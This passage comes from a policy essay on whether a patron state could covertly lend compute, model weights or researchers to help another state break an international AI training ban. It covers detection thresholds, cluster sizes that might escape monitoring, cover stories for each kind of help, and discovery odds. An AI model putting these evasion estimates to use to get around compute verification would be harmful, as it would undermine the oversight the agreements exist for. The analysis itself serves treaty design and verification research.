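The draft is weaker on finished models. It limits the training of new models and the further training of old ones, but no article expressly forbids a member from handing over the weights of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that developers have already published the weights of many such models and that nobody can stop people from using them. This reasoning does not cover a closed model that a patron passes on privately. The chip rules would restrict such a gift somewhat, because a state could not legally keep chips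 with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total outside a monitored site. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so they would not fit in the memory of the chips a state could keep unmonitored.

Scher and colleagues also consider data centers in third countries, but as a safeguard. Members worried that one of them might leave could move key AI infrastructure there, where others could seize or destroy it. A recipient that built its secret data center on a patron's soil would also risk having it seized or destroyed.

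Other proposals pay less attention to third states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's. Three include export controls on AI chips. Only MIRI's considers limits on renting computing power to non-members, as a possible addition. Its current draft would let a non-member rent chips in a member state if monitors could confirm that it was not using them for banned training.

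Koopmanschap and Barten found that most of the proposals concentrate on data centers that governments have already declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, which rely on the chips themselves, on equipment outside the chips, and on people. A parallel report from a University of Oxford team, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), analyzes several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the team is based, describes the difficulty as showing one government that another is keeping the rules while protecting the secrets of both. Such checks could catch a member that lent its monitored machines to a cheat, but they would do little about a patron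 that never let inspectors in.

### Patrons the agreement could not easily reach

China broke no treaty promise when it helped Pakistan, because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A patron that stayed outside an AI agreement would be just as free to help. MIRI's draft agreement would deny chips to non-members and encourage, but not require, members to look for dangerous AI work in those countries. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would also let any member with credible evidence take "protective actions" against any state, including non-members. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes, though sanctions should normally come first, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

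How much this matters depends on who stays out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other state. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, also relies on the two governments to delay superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, that deal would begin with them and eventually include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. The remaining outsiders would then have few chips to lend. When a reader asked a MIRI researcher how the agreement would stop development by groups beyond its reach, such as drug cartels, the researcher called this "a non-trivial problem" and promised a separate article on countries outside the agreement.

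The case might be harder if the patron were the United States or China. In MIRI's draft agreement, these two countries make up the council that approves inspections of suspicious sites, and both must consent, so either could block an inspection of a state it was secretly helping. The other could still investigate with its own intelligence agencies and act on what it found, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the dispute would set the agreement's two founders against each other. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other.

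### How soon others might notice

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to hide them. The chances fall sharply below that size. If a state tried to hide its machines, they think nobody could rule out secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They admit that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

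These sizes determine what a hidden program could do before others found it. Four of the eight proposals set a limit on training. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations, and two others allow up to 10²⁷, about twice what Grok 4's training took. The times below use the rate of useful work calculated earlier for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues assume a higher rate, so their times for the lower limit are a little over half as long.

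| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Expert view of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 hours | 7 months | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 5.7 years | Likely, but uncertain if someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 57 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 7 months | Centuries | Difficult |

A state could exceed the lower limit without a patron, using a thousand chips for three weeks, possibly before anyone noticed. Exceeding the higher limit in a useful time takes about 100,000 chips, which few states could assemble alone. A patron's compute would therefore save the most time for programs aiming at the higher limit, which would also be the easiest to detect.

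That relationship could weaken. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, work that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 3,700. Their draft would ban much of the research behind this trend, but they concede that some progress may continue. Smaller programs would be harder to find and would have less need for a patron.

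Nobody knows how many chips governments would fail to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 would escape monitoring, and that the number would fall as chips wore out. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent would be the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, twice the loan considered earlier, though these chips are probably scattered among many owners.

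Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The prosecutions described earlier account for only about 20,000. If the higher estimate is closer to the truth, a well-connected state might gather enough chips without a patron, and a loan would save it much less time.

Estimates of how quickly a covert program would be detected are scarcer than estimates of size. Under the timetable from Scher and colleagues, authorities register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. But that timetable mostly describes cooperative owners, not a search for a state that lies. Once a member suspects another, their draft requires the accused state to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Inspectors can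 enter a site within 24 hours of the council's call.

It is unclear how long suspicion would take to form. The American embassy in Israel first heard of the Dimona reactor two and a half years after construction began. A program with 100,000 borrowed chips could pass the higher limit in seven months, so detection that slow would come too late.

Detection could be much faster in a data center that inspectors already monitor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that detects training from a site's electricity use. In long training runs, it catches most disguised training within a day. A patron's declared data centers would therefore be a poor place to host a covert program, because the recipient would need them for months. The test cannot help where nobody can measure the power.

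Some doubt would remain whatever methods were used, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. An article in War on the Rocks compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Governments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake with their instruments, and each side's position on inspections was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

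### Would a patron want to help?

Kroenig found that states were more likely to give sensitive nuclear help when they shared an enemy with the recipient, were too weak to invade it, and did not depend on a superpower. If the same conditions are applied to AI, they rule out most of the states with spare computing power. The entries below are judgments, and whether the patron and recipient share an enemy depends on the pair.

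| Possible patron | Could it invade the recipient? | Does it depend on a superpower? | Compute to lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In most cases | No | More than anyone |
| China | Only its neighbors | No | Enough for 100,000 H100s |
| Saudi Arabia or the UAE | Few states | Yes, for chips | Some, and growing |
| Russia | Only its neighbors | Less than most states | Probably little |

China helping a distant state against a common rival fits Kroenig's theory best. But the theory is based on about half a dozen suppliers, and the Soviet Union helped China although it was strong enough to invade. The theory's condition about invasion also applies imperfectly to AI. A powerful state has reason to fear a neighbor's bomb because the bomb makes invasion too dangerous, but nobody knows whether an advanced AI model would do the same. A powerful patron might also risk less by lending compute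 than by giving away a weapon design, since it could later cut off access to the compute.

A patron's best reason to help may be the chance of getting a strong AI model in return. If the recipient trained one, it could easily send the patron a copy, and the patron could still pass every inspection at home. China's exchange with Pakistan worked a little like this, since Pakistan repaid China with centrifuge technology. A patron under close inspection might also see a less closely watched friendly state as a place to continue work it had promised to stop.

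Payment is a weaker reason to help. At $2 per H100-hour, renting out 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion a year. That would matter to a small government, but most states with that many chips have more to lose. Saudi Arabia, for example, would risk its future supply of American chips. Kroenig also found no sign that money drove nuclear transfers.

A patron government has some deniability, since it can describe a secret user as an ordinary cloud customer. But under an agreement like MIRI's, which makes each government responsible for training on its territory, that excuse would fail once others had proof of the training.

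Despite these attractions, a patron with hidden chips could run the program at home and keep the results instead of helping another state, unless it lacked researchers or wanted the other state to take the risk. If its chips were in declared sites, a treaty limit on training might leave some of them idle, so the patron would give up little by lending them, but inspectors would be watching those machines.

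The patron might also lose control of the result, since it could not take back model weights once the recipient had them. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everybody, including whoever helped build it. A government that signed an agreement because it believed this would have little motive to help another party cheat. One that doubted the danger and signed mainly to slow its rivals might be more willing to help.

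Studies of verification tend to assume that most governments take the danger seriously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), for example, assumes committed political support for preventing major AI risks. This is reasonable for studying the technical problem, but it leaves out the governments most likely to become patrons.

Finally, under MIRI's draft, a patron would risk punishment along with the recipient. The MIRI researcher expects leaders who feared extinction to issue ultimatums and destroy another country's AI infrastructure if necessary. Penalties for nuclear assistance have been much milder. France faced little punishment for helping Israel, and Washington agreed to nuclear trade with China a year after concluding that China had helped Pakistan. If governments treated AI patrons as they treated nuclear ones, the threat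 would deter few of them. Stronger enforcement is plausible only if leaders share MIRI's fears, and even then a threat to bomb the data centers of a nuclear-armed patron would be hard to believe.

### What a patron adds to the risk of discovery

When a patron helps a covert program, officials in a second government know the secret, that country's companies and engineers become involved, and money moves between the two countries. Several proposals include ways to detect these signs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, includes financial intelligence and the detection of illegal chip sales. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check a ban on research, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by informally weighing costs and benefits. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers protection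 and asylum, and a patron adds a second government whose staff might accept.

Different kinds of help would leave different traces.

| Help | What others might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | Sales and customs records, missing chips | Ordinary trade |
| Remote use of data centers | Network traffic, power use, cloud staff | A commercial customer |
| Model weights | Little, apart from what insiders reveal | The recipient built on a published model |
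| Researchers | Experts leaving their usual jobs | A university exchange |

Researchers may be easier to track than one would expect from how many there are, because few have the most valuable experience. The MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in AI methods would fall to about a third of its present rate, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate. If it is roughly right, governments could watch most of the people whom a recipient would want to borrow. But the researcher also says early evidence suggests that about two-thirds of recent advances in methods came from experiments using less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A few visiting experts could therefore do useful work on a group of chips too small to be monitored under MIRI's draft.

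Innocent explanations would probably work better for a covert AI program than they did for nuclear programs. Companies routinely rent computing power to each other, and a loan of 100,000 H100s would be a tiny share of the world's total. But according to Miller, open nuclear energy programs attracted suspicion, and large AI data centers might too. A state with no AI industry would look even stranger if it suddenly hosted many foreign engineers.

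Even so, a patron could raise the chance of discovery in any given month and still lower the chance that the program is discovered before it finishes, because the program would take less time. Suppose a state has 20,000 H100s and needs 17 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. With 100,000 more from a patron, it would need under three months. If the unaided program had a 3 percent chance of being discovered each month, it would have about a 40 percent chance of being discovered before the run finished. If the patron's involvement tripled the monthly chance to 9 percent, the chance over the shorter run would be only about 23 percent. The monthly chance would have to rise about sixfold before the patron's help made discovery during the run more likely.

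The monthly chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that compute determines how long the program takes. If the recipient's engineers still needed a year to prepare, the patron's chips would not shorten the program, and the extra people and payments would only add to the risk of discovery. The calculation also assumes that discovery after the training run would not matter because the recipient would already have the weights, but other governments could still destroy the machines needed to use them.
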